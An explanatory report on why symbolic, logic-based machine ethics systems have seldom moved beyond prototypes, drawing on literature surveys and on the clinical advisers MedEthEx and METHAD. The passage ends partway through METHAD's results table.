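# Why logic-based ethical AI has rarely been put to use

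## What symbolic ethical AI is, and what counts as deployment

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to make machines take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe the goal as machine behaviour that is ethically acceptable toward human users and perhaps toward other machines. The older field of computer ethics is mostly about how people ought to use computers.

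Symbolic ethical AI is the branch of machine ethics in which people write norms in a formal language, as rules, logical formulas or duties, and a program reasons from them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with "soft" machine ethics, which relies on statistics and machine learning. People can read, dispute and change the principles written in a symbolic system, whereas a learned system may predict which actions people approve of without containing a statement of any principle.

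Projects also differ in where their norms come from. Top-down work starts from stated principles, often those of an ethical theory, while bottom-up work starts from cases or human judgements. Top-down projects tend to use symbolic methods, but some bottom-up programs also produce written rules, which they learn from cases.

Since the early 2000s, researchers have described dozens of symbolic ethical AI systems, but very few have gone into ordinary use. The explanation depends partly on which machines count as ethical and what counts as use.

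### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed the field's most familiar classification in 2006 and explained it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

- An **ethical-impact agent** is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has a design that takes care of ethical considerations, usually safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and checks the balance first, though nothing in its program represents honesty.
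- An **explicit ethical agent** processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had only fiction to offer here: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A **full ethical agent** makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The example is a normal adult human.

Moor advised the field to aim at explicit agents. Symbolic ethical AI is one kind of explicit agent, but Moor allowed that a machine might also acquire ethical knowledge through neural network training.

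The difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, as Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. For example, a medical device might be built not to exceed a maximum dose. Its engineers would probably call this a safety limit, while a machine ethicist could write it as a prohibition on harming the patient, and the device would behave identically either way. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) add in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot, their own example of an implicit agent, is an agent at all. The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

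It is also unclear whether explicit agents are preferable. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), Dennis and Slavkovik argue that implicit agents are clearly better where possible, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine. They think explicit ethics becomes necessary when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that. Yet Charisi and colleagues, including both Dennis and Slavkovik, hold that symbolic methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context. Together, these claims leave symbolic ethical AI a fairly narrow range of settings that are too varied for a fixed safety limit but orderly enough to describe in advance. Parts of medicine and elder care may qualify, which is perhaps one reason so many prototypes come from those fields.

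### Writing a norm as a rule

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it does not. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) considers deontic logic suitable for ethical systems that resemble a code of law, with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, and unsuitable for theories that judge acts by their consequences. Standard deontic logic also handles exceptions poorly. O(remind) and O(not remind) contradict each other, so an author who states a general duty must write every exception into it from the start.

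Non-monotonic logics handle exceptions by letting new information defeat an earlier conclusion, whereas in classical logic a proved conclusion still holds when premises are added. A rule in a non-monotonic logic can therefore hold by default. Dyoub and colleagues assume general agreement that ethical rules are defaults of this kind.

Answer set programming is a practical way to run such rules. Each rule has the form

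`H ← A1, …, Am, not Am+1, …, not An`

and means that H is true if A1 to Am are true and the program can safely assume the remaining conditions to be false. A solver then computes the "answer sets", the stable collections of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. A program may have one answer set, several or none.

Suppose a care robot should remind a patient to take medication, unless the patient refuses, and suppose the refusal should not count if missing the dose would cause serious harm. Two rules are enough:

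`remind ← due, not waived`
`waived ← refused, not harm`

Here `due` means that a dose is due, `refused` that the patient has declined it, and `harm` that missing it would be seriously harmful. The conclusion changes as facts arrive:

| Facts supplied | What the program derives | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | stays quiet |
| `due` | `remind` | reminds the patient |
| `due`, `refused` | `waived` | leaves the patient alone |
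| `due`, `refused`, `harm` | `remind` | reminds the patient again |

The third line withdraws a conclusion that the second line supported, and the fourth restores it. (A real robot would more likely call a nurse at that point than repeat itself, but the structure of the rules would be the same.)

The logic in this example is easier than supplying the three facts it needs. The first, `due`, needs a prescription schedule, a clock and a record of doses already taken. The second needs a component that turns speech or gesture into a yes or a no, and a decision about whether a patient who says "later" has refused. The third combines a medical judgement, which varies with the drug, the patient and the hours elapsed, with an ethical judgement about how much harm is serious. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into discrete propositions, and that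 a programmer can implement a term from a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. Dennis and Slavkovik find that the machine ethics literature generally assumes the ethical reasoner will receive such information, but seldom states this assumption.

Missing facts matter too. The condition `not harm` succeeds whenever nobody has entered `harm`, so if no doctor has assessed the drug, the program treats a refusal as harmless. The author could instead write

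`waived ← refused, safe`

where a doctor has to confirm `safe`. With no assessment on file, the robot would then go on reminding a patient who has said no. One version gives autonomy the benefit of the doubt and the other gives it to the patient's health, and the programmer has to choose between them even if the ethical code that the robot implements is silent on the matter.

New rules can also collide with old ones. Imagine that the author adds a constraint, which is a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow, to forbid waking a sleeping patient with a reminder:

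`← remind, asleep`

When a dose is due and the patient is asleep, the first rule produces a reminder and the constraint excludes it. The program then has no answer set, so the robot gets no instruction until someone writes another exception. This is a small example of brittleness, meaning failure on cases the rule writers did not foresee. The encoding cost is the labour of writing the rules and the facts they depend on, and of keeping both current.

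### Time, learning, checking and control

The two rules don't account for time. If a patient refuses at eight o'clock and changes their mind at nine, `refused` should hold only between those times. The event calculus is a logic that represents events and the conditions each one starts or ends, so a program can derive what holds at a given moment. Selmer Bringsjord's group combined it with obligations, permissions and prohibitions in a system called the deontic cognitive event calculus, and used automated theorem proving to derive what a robot ought to do. Dennis and Slavkovik accept such derivations as correct as long as the concepts people supply capture the values of the community the machine serves, a demanding condition that no theorem prover can check.

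In inductive logic programming, a user provides positive and negative examples along with background knowledge, and an algorithm searches for rules that fit them. In the care example, clinicians might label situations "remind" or "leave alone", and the algorithm might find rules close to the two above. Dyoub and colleagues favour the method for machine ethics because it can generalise from few examples and produces rules that people can read. The method still requires encoding work, since somebody has to choose the terms that describe each case and find experts who agree on the labels.

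In model checking, engineers build a model of every possible execution of a finished design, and an algorithm checks a logical property against that model. The reminder program is small enough to check by hand. Its three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, and the original two rules yield `remind` in both combinations that contain `due` and `harm`. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a larger check on ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans by ranking the ethical concerns each plan violates. The researchers replaced the planner with a component that generated plans at random, labelled with combinations of concerns, so that the checker covered every combination. They showed that ETHAN selected a plan only if all the others violated some more serious concern. The proof covers only the choice between labelled plans, not whether a real planner would label them correctly.

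Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, lists further limits of checking a system before use. The number of combinations can grow beyond what a computer can handle. Engineers often have to translate the system into the checker's language at least partly by hand, with no guarantee that the translation is faithful. The check also cannot fully cover an agent that keeps learning afterwards. Costantini therefore wants additional checks while the system runs, but these too examine only the properties a designer thought to specify.

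An ethical governor is a module that checks each proposed action against norms and blocks or changes those that break them. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed the original for autonomous weapons. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, the governor intercepts commands from the robot's main control system. If a command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation in logical form and vetoes the action if it would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. Its reasoning is not based on a formal logical theory, so its conclusions lack the guarantee that a theorem prover would give. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, and that a healthcare version followed. The credit is questionable, because advisory programs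 such as MedEthEx, from 2006, are older. A governor is practical because engineers can add it to a machine that has no other ethical reasoning, though it still depends on what that machine can perceive.

### From formal model to routine use

Researchers use the word "system" for anything from a page of axioms to a working robot. A six-step scale distinguishes these cases, but it is a working convention, not an established standard.

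| Step | What exists | The reminder robot at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Norms and definitions on paper | The two rules, with an argument that serious harm always restores the reminder |
| Running program | Code that returns verdicts on facts typed in by hand | A solver that prints `remind` |
| Simulation | Code that controls an agent in an artificial environment | A simulated patient who refuses some doses |
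| Laboratory robot | A physical machine under the researchers' control | A robot that reminds a researcher playing the patient |
| Trial with users | Intended users try the system for a limited period | Residents of a care home use the robot for a month, with the team on call |
| Routine use | People outside the research team rely on the system in ordinary life or work | The care home runs the robot every day and answers for missed doses |

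Software that only gives advice can skip the laboratory robot step. The scale measures use, not merit, so a crude set of rules may reach the last step even if an elegant logic stays at the first. Thomas Powers's proposal for a machine that tests its maxims against Kant's categorical imperative is an example of a formal model, and Dyoub and colleagues found that it had not been implemented.

In this report, deployment means routine use by people outside the research team, with consequences if the system is wrong. Trials don't count, although a trial of a medical system can come close, since its errors may have real consequences for patients. In a trial, the researchers choose the participants, explain the system, stand ready to step in, and leave on an agreed date. In routine use, an institution has to pay for the system, accept liability for it, keep its drug data current and train the night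 staff. Most of the proposed explanations for the scarcity of symbolic ethical AI, such as high costs, disputed norms or a lack of buyers, concern these burdens. Counting trials as deployment would obscure the stage at which those explanations are supposed to apply.

Success at one step is also weak evidence about the next. Alan Winfield's group built robots with a "consequence engine", which simulates the results of each possible action, including its effects on people nearby, before the robot moves. Researchers then modelled a simplified version on a five-by-five grid and used a model checker to calculate how often the robot would rescue a person from danger. Dennis and Slavkovik report that the calculated probabilities differed greatly from the experimental results. They attribute this in large part to differences between the modelled environment and the experimental one, and a care home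 would differ much more from both.

The word "implementation" also needs caution. Tolmeijer and colleagues included a paper in their survey of implementations if it reported building a system, described one in enough detail for someone else to build, or offered a language for writing ethical cases. That rule is reasonable for a survey of methods, but inclusion in such a survey does not show that anyone has run the system described, let alone used it.

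## How large the gap is according to the surveys

None of the main surveys of machine ethics has a category for systems in routine use. They do cover earlier steps, such as whether researchers tested a system and whether it can take in the facts of a case without help. Most of the figures come from three surveys whose papers were chosen in different ways.

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature systematically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of one branch of the field, calls theirs the only systematic review in machine ethics. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, selected prominent systems and compared ten of them in more detail. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, cover more recent work and aim to represent the field but do not claim to cover all of it.

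### Forty-eight machines

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight academic databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" or "artificial morality". The searches returned 706 results, including duplicates, and the team kept 37. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified. This gave them 49 papers describing 48 machines, which could be robots or software.

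The table shows what they found. They report most of these figures as approximate percentages, which the last column converts into numbers of papers.

| Feature | Share | Papers, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a specific domain | just over a quarter | about 13 |
| No evaluation, or only an informal one | over half | 25 or more |
| Uses a real or simulated robot | around 25% | about 12 |
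| Processes its input automatically | 27% | about 13 |
| Explains its output | nearly 35% | about 17 |
| Has a user interface | around one in five | about 10 |
| Lets the user give feedback | under 17% | about 8 |
| Comes with source code | "rarely" | no figure |

An informal evaluation means that the researchers walked through a few example scenarios or reported that the results looked reasonable. In about half of the papers with a more formal evaluation, the researchers prove that the system meets a specification. In the rest, they test its output against an outside standard, which may be the judgement of experts or lay people, or the law. A system can therefore pass such a test before any of its intended users has seen it.

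The figure for automatic input is probably the most relevant to deployment. With automatic input, the medication robot in the example would work out for itself that the patient has refused, instead of waiting for somebody to type `refused`. Almost three quarters of the implementations need a person to prepare the input in some way. This would be a serious obstacle for a robot that has to act on its own in a care home. It matters less for a program that only gives advice, since doctors and nurses already enter a lot of data by hand, but such a program needs an interface, and only about one in five of the machines had one.

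These percentages don't show how many systems had several of the features at once. At most a fifth of the systems had both automatic input and a user interface, and possibly none did. Tolmeijer and colleagues also caution that many of the machines were prototypes, whose makers focused more on the ethics than on the user. That would explain the low usability scores, but the systems would still need much more development before a hospital could use them.

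The classification seems fairly reliable, though much of it depends on what the papers mention. The team sent a draft to 45 researchers whose systems it had classified and received 18 replies. Six agreed with the classification, and twelve proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The team then changed six features across four papers. If a paper on a new logic did not mention an existing user interface, and its author was among the 27 who did not reply, the classification would still be wrong on that point.

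### Ten systems compared

Of the ten systems Nallur examines, developers ran user studies for three and simulations for five, but ran neither for four. Six of the ten have open code.

The last column of this table places each system on the six-step scale from formal model to routine use. The placements are inferences from what Nallur records, and some could be a step too high or too low.

| System | User study | Simulation | Open code | Highest step probably reached |
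|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldercare robot that ranks its actions by duties | yes | yes | yes | laboratory robot, perhaps a trial |
| Ethical governor for a robot that assists Parkinson's patients and their carers | yes | no | no | laboratory robot, perhaps a trial |
| HERA, a reasoner that can apply several ethical theories | yes | yes | yes | simulation, perhaps a trial |
| Humanoid robot that follows Asimov's laws | no | yes | yes, link not found | laboratory robot |
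| Event calculus program that traces the causes of outcomes | no | yes | yes | simulation |
| Reinforcement learner that faces ethical dilemmas | no | yes | yes | simulation |
| Agents that judge their own and others' actions | no | no | yes, link not found | running program |
| ETHAN, the program that ranks emergency plans | no | no | no | running program |
| Method for choosing the best set of norms | no | no | no | formal model, perhaps a running program |
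| Agent that learns its values without resisting changes to them | no | no | no | formal model |

The three systems with user studies are the hardest to place on the scale. Nallur introduces the criterion as evaluation in place, or in actual human environments, which is close to a trial with users. But the table gives only a yes or no, not the number of participants, who they were or how long the study lasted. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the governor for Parkinson's care as tested against the judgement of non-experts. Patients and carers could have lived with the robot for a while, or volunteers could have watched it and rated its behaviour, and these would be different steps on the scale.

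The column for simulations also hides some differences. Experiments with the robot that follows Asimov's laws used two physical humanoid robots, one of which played the part of a human. This puts it at the laboratory step, although Nallur can only mark it as a simulation. Because there is no column for proof, ETHAN gets a "no" in all three columns even though its developers checked it with a model checker. Nallur mentions that verifying four properties took four days.

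Open code lets other people run a system and check its developers' claims. Nallur marks six of the ten systems as open but gives working addresses for only four, and reports that the other two could not be found at the time of writing. An outsider could therefore have downloaded four of them in 2020. That is a higher share than "rarely" suggests, perhaps because Nallur chose well-known systems.

Ten systems are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, finding user studies for three of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The ten are a selection of prominent work, which probably has a higher rate of user studies than the field as a whole.

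Nallur's passing remarks are more informative about deployment than the table. MedEthEx, the medical advice program from 2006, was a proof of concept that was never presented to users in its intended setting. (Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as tested, with experts as the standard.) The eldercare robot comes from the same research team, which moved from software to simulated robots and then to real ones. Nallur recommends this progression as a way to remove ethical bugs "before actual deployment in the real world", which implies that deployment had not yet happened. Nallur also doesn't consider the need for machines to adapt to changing social norms an immediate problem, because most of the systems do not last long enough for it to arise.

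### Evaluation in top-down and bottom-up work

Zhong and colleagues record where the norms in each paper they survey come from, how the system decides and how the researchers evaluated it. Nearly half of the papers with a top-down approach have no evaluation, while most of those with a bottom-up approach have one.

Learned systems are easier to test, which explains part of the difference. Their developers already have cases labelled with human judgements, and can hold some back to see how well the system predicts those judgements. One example is Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions about everyday situations. Its developers scored it on an existing benchmark, compared it with GPT-3 and checked its answers against those of paid online workers. People who write ethical rules in logic rarely have similar data, so they have to construct a proof or design an experiment.

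Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason for the missing evaluations, one that matters more for deployment. They think the main cause may be that researchers never implemented their ideas fully enough for anyone to run and test them, especially in top-down work. If they are right, a considerable part of the symbolic literature stopped at the first step of the scale, as a formal model. However, they do not count the unfinished systems, and a missing evaluation is weak evidence that no program existed, since a team may have had working code and published only the theory.

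Evaluation also doesn't guarantee that a system is ready for use. Delphi did well in its developers' tests, but members of the public who tried it complained of inconsistent and offensive answers, and found they could change a verdict by rewording the question. The contrast between top-down and bottom-up papers may therefore reflect how easy each kind of system is to score more than how close it is to deployment.

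In the earlier survey, over half of the papers had an informal evaluation or none. Zhong and colleagues do not count a walk through example scenarios as an evaluation, so their "no evaluation" covers much of what Tolmeijer and colleagues call "informal". But the newer figure is for top-down papers alone and the older one is for all approaches, so comparing them can't show whether practice improved between 2020 and 2025.

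"Top-down" is not quite the same as "symbolic" either. Zhong and colleagues class MedEthEx and other systems that learn explicit rules from examples as hybrids, so the figure of nearly half leaves out some of the best-known symbolic work. It may also include top-down systems that calculate utilities and contain few written norms. The problem is milder in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. They don't give separate figures for symbolic systems, but logical reasoning was the most common technique in their sample, and only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning.

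Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that almost three quarters of the papers they surveyed proposed a general method rather than one for a particular domain, and Zhong and colleagues report that most current approaches are not specific to a domain. This suggests that most of the work is some distance from use, because a hospital or a care home can only install a system that does a particular job there. Both surveys found relatively many systems in medicine, which Zhong and colleagues think may be because medicine already has established ethical principles.

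This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the surveys were independent, because they largely describe the same systems. Seven of Nallur's ten systems also appear among the 48 machines, as does earlier work by two of the other three teams. Zhong and colleagues discuss many of the same papers.

### What a count of papers can't show

A survey of papers would count a robot used in a hundred care homes the same as a sketch of a system. It also describes each system only as it was at publication. If a company had licensed one of the 48 machines two years later, the entry would be the same. To find out which systems were put to use, somebody would have to contact each research team or search hospitals' purchasing records. Tolmeijer and colleagues did write to the authors, but to ask whether the classification was correct.

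The ratio of theory to working systems must be higher than the survey suggests. Tolmeijer and colleagues left out purely theoretical work, so their total understates how much theory there is. They also accepted systems that existed only on paper, so the figure of 48 overstates how many programs anyone has run. Nobody can calculate the true ratio from these numbers, and the 706 search results don't show how much theory was left out, because they also include duplicates and papers rejected for other reasons.

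The search would also probably miss a system that had succeeded. A company that sells a product has little reason to publish a paper on it, and less reason to call it "machine ethics" or "artificial morality". Tolmeijer and colleagues required ethical behaviour to be the main focus, and excluded papers that mention ethical considerations while describing a machine built for something else. Most commercial products would fail that requirement even if papers were published on them. A hospital system that refuses to release a patient's records without consent enforces a norm with ethical content, but its makers would describe it as record-keeping software. The surveys were not designed to determine whether such rule-based systems should count.

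*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* adds that the boundaries of the field are vague and that any systematic review, even of a single method, is likely to miss some work. The omissions would barely affect the estimate of deployment if they were a few academic prototypes, but a single widely used product would change it.

The surveys therefore can't supply a deployment rate, because they didn't cover whether any of the 48 machines were in use. They do support the conclusion that most of the academic systems, at the time of publication, lacked something that routine use would require, and the more advanced ones are described as prototypes and experiments. If many had since gone into use, the later surveys would probably have mentioned it, because a system with a record of real use would be an obvious example for a field that has trouble evaluating its work. This argument from silence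 is reasonable for systems that the survey authors knew well, but it has almost no force for industrial systems that they never searched for.

### Comparison with a neighbouring field

Academic prototypes in any field seldom become products, so the figures would mean more with a baseline. Assistive technology (devices and software for people with disabilities) offers a rough comparison. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) reviews 100 papers, 85 of which presented a working demonstration or examples of the system's output. Researchers had evaluated 27 of those 85 systems (32%) in studies with people.

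This is very close to the three in ten that Nallur found, though the match may be partly luck because the sample of ten is small and selective. It still suggests that user studies are also scarce outside machine ethics, and that some of the gap may have nothing to do with logic or moral disagreement. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and researchers can often publish without them.

Assistive technology also shows that the rate of user testing in papers is a poor guide to use. Many blind people rely every day on software that reads text aloud, regardless of what proportion of academic prototypes reaches users. That field has manufacturers and customers outside the research literature. For symbolic ethical AI, evidence of use has to come from the histories of individual systems and from the industries where written rules already govern what machines may do.

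## Ethical advice for clinicians: MedEthEx and METHAD

Clinical ethics attracts programmers because it has a short, widely taught list of principles and many published cases that ethicists have already discussed. The list comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Under their approach, principlism, clinicians should do good for the patient (beneficence), avoid doing harm (non-maleficence), respect the patient's choices (autonomy) and distribute care fairly (justice).

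Each principle is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed seven such duties and left people to resolve conflicts between them by intuition. A program needs another method. MedEthEx and METHAD, the two best-known advisers for clinicians, both derive theirs from cases that ethicists have judged.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which already had a procedure for choosing between actions. They implemented it in a program called JEREMY. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the action would be (from −2 to 2) and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The team concluded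 that machines could follow this theory at least as well as people, but rejected the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

They turned to principlism partly because it has four duties instead of seven. They also thought that health workers would know the facts a program would need, and that biomedical ethicists agree with each other more than ethicists in other applied fields do.

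### How MedEthEx compares two actions

MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice plays no part in this dilemma, so three duties remain.

Each action gets a score on each duty. For non-maleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe, preventable harm. Scores of +1 and −1 stand for lesser harm, and 0 means the action neither prevents nor causes harm. Beneficence uses the same five values to measure changes in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands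 the situation and is free from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

In one of the published cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The scores are:

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Difference (accept minus try again) |
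|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The ethicists say to accept the patient's decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. Simple addition would favor trying again, which totals +3, over accepting, which totals −2.

Giving autonomy more weight doesn't solve the problem. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. Here the verdict is to try again, which leads by two points on non-maleficence and two on beneficence and trails by two on autonomy. Suppose the program multiplied the differences by fixed positive weights, *n* for non-maleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. To get both verdicts right, it would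 need

`3a > 4n + 4b` (antibiotic)
`2n + 2b > 2a` (chemotherapy)

Doubling the second line gives `4n + 4b > 4a`, and since 4a is more than 3a, the first line can't also be true. This supports Anderson and colleagues' claim that linear weights can't express how the duties relate, which is one of their reasons for learning logical rules instead.

### From four verdicts to a rule

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases, including the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. In the third, a patient refused medication for the symptoms of a passing virus because of a false rumour about its safety, and the right answer was to accept the refusal. In the fourth, a patient with a large facial growth refused simple surgery, apparently because of depression, and the right answer was to try again. Swapping the two actions in each case also gave a negative example, a pair in which the first action is not better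 than the second.

From these eight examples, inductive logic programming derived a relation, `supersedes(A, B)`, which means that action A is ethically preferable to action B. It is true if the differences, A minus B, meet every condition in at least one row of this table:

| Learned from | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 |
| Virus | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
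| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Facial surgery | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

The algorithm makes each row as permissive as it can without letting in a negative example. In the first row, for instance, it could ignore harm and benefit, but it could not lower the autonomy condition from 3 to 2 because that would have let in the swapped chemotherapy case, in which accepting the refusal is wrong.

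In words, the professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some preventable harm or cost the patient a large benefit. In the notation of the medication robot's rules, this is

`try_again ← impaired, harm`
`try_again ← impaired, large_benefit`

where `impaired` means that the decision is less than fully autonomous.

This dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. The rule recommends accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, it recommends accepting the two in which the patient risks no harm and gives up at most a modest benefit.

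Four of the 18 cases were for training, and the rule also gave the intended verdict in the other 14. This test is limited because the verdicts for both groups came from the same sources, a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist. The scoring system can also distinguish only these 18 cases, so the test shows that four well-chosen examples are enough to recover a two-line rule, but not how the rule would do with real patients. Anderson and colleagues valued the result partly as philosophy, because it supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit and shows how a principle can emerge from judgements about particular cases.

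The rule is less reliable outside this dilemma. Three duties allow 729 combinations of differences, and each added duty multiplies that number by nine. Only 36 of the 729 can arise in this dilemma (the 18 cases read in both directions). The algorithm treats the rest as acceptable until somebody supplies a counterexample. Suppose two actions score equally on beneficence and autonomy, but one is a single point better on non-maleficence. The second row of the table is true whichever action comes first, so the rule ranks each above the other. This contradiction never occurs in the refusal dilemma, where autonomy always differs by two or three points, but it could occur in the other dilemmas with the same three duties on which the team hoped to try the rule.

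Most of the difficulty for a clinician is in the scoring. If the doctor in the antibiotic case rated the decision as slightly less than autonomous, the score for accepting it would fall from +2 to +1 and the advice would change to "try again". The rule does not help the clinician decide whether a religious conviction is a settled value or an irrational fear. MedEthEx has an interface that uses knowledge from ethicists to convert answers to a series of questions into scores, but the person seeking advice still has to supply the answers.

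Anderson and colleagues had practical reasons to start with an adviser instead of an autonomous machine. People could supply the data, the public would probably accept advice more easily, and the program could leave the hardest decisions to its user. But according to Nallur's survey, they never presented MedEthEx to users in its intended setting.

### METHAD's map of the principles

METHAD covers a much wider range of dilemmas, including consent in minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. Its developers, at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Cambridge, wanted to know whether a program could handle the variety of cases that reach a clinical ethics committee. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) consider MedEthEx the only previous attempt at an advisory system for clinical ethics. They point out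 that a competent patient's right to refuse treatment is already law, and that clinicians face many dilemmas whose solutions are more controversial.

METHAD's developers decided against purely symbolic methods for two reasons. Logical rules treat a statement as either true or false, whereas ethics committees often need something in between. Medical cases also involve many interacting factors, which would require a long list of convoluted rules.

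METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map instead, which is a network of concepts joined by weighted arrows. Some concepts are facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others are principles, such as autonomy. At each step, the program recalculates the value of every concept from the concepts that point to it:

`new value of i = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wk·xk)`

The x's are the current values of those concepts, the w's are the weights of their arrows, and f is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative weight means that one concept lowers another.

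As an invented example, suppose decision-making capacity affects autonomy with a weight of 0.9 and adulthood affects it with a weight of 0.4. With the common logistic function for f, autonomy would be about 0.79 for an adult with full capacity and 0.60 for an adult with none. This value is then used to calculate the values of other concepts, perhaps including one that represents following the patient's wishes. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, and one of them is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

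Medical staff enter 20 pieces of information, alone or together with the patient:

- For **beneficence**, they estimate how much the treatment could improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. They also describe the likely course without treatment and, on a sliding scale, whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one.
- For **non-maleficence**, they estimate possible losses in the same way and add the patient's willingness to take the risk.
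- For **autonomy**, they rate the patient's capacity to decide on four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, the program also takes account of how well an advance directive fits the situation, or how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. When nobody knows those wishes, it should rely on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

METHAD leaves out justice, as MedEthEx did. Anderson and colleagues had hoped to add it later and thought that bioethicists might agree about it even if other ethicists did not. Sixteen years later, Meier and colleagues found no such agreement. Libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories define a fair distribution differently, and health systems differ accordingly. The British National Health Service weighs the cost of a treatment against its benefits, while American health care has traditionally put more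 responsibility on individuals. Including justice would have meant choosing a health policy, so METHAD assesses only what is right for the individual patient and leaves questions such as cost to the user.

METHAD is only partly symbolic. People chose the concepts, gave them readable names and decided which ones should affect each other, but an algorithm learned the weight of each connection from examples. Ethicists can inspect a weight and object to it, which would be very hard in a large neural network. But each weight is a number rather than a norm such as "accept every fully autonomous refusal". MedEthEx also learned from examples, but it learned a rule that people can read and apply without a computer.

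### Training METHAD on published cases

The team considered three sources of verdicts for training. They rejected court rulings because law and ethics sometimes differ, and surveys of the public because a short survey question can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They chose cases that clinical ethics committees had reviewed, and took them from seven published collections instead of their own hospital's files to reduce regional influence.

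This produced 69 cases. For each, the team worked out the input values and recorded whether the verdict was for or against the treatment. Where the source gave no verdict, the institute's ethicists predicted what a committee would most likely decide. METHAD's results therefore measure its agreement with a mixture of textbook verdicts and the team's predictions of committee decisions.

A genetic algorithm set the weights. It started with random sets, kept those whose recommendations came closest to the recorded verdicts, combined them into new sets and occasionally made random changes. The team also added variants of the cases with one value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which facts matter.

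The first version of METHAD's algorithm handled competent patients who refuse a highly beneficial treatment poorly, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. Its recommendations for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the recorded verdicts. In many of the training cases, a large medical benefit with few side effects had favoured treatment, and the algorithm had not learned that autonomy can override this. The team corrected the problem by adding case variants in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx had learned the same exception from one example, because a rule can make autonomy decisive whatever the other scores are. METHAD's algorithm had to approximate it by adjusting weights that also affect every other kind of case.

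### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

To test METHAD, the team split the cases into three parts, trained it on two and tested it on the third, rotating the parts so that each served as the test set once. They trained ten versions for each split and averaged the results. A recommendation of 0.5 or higher counted as approval of the treatment.

| Kind of case | Cases | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on test cases |
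|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
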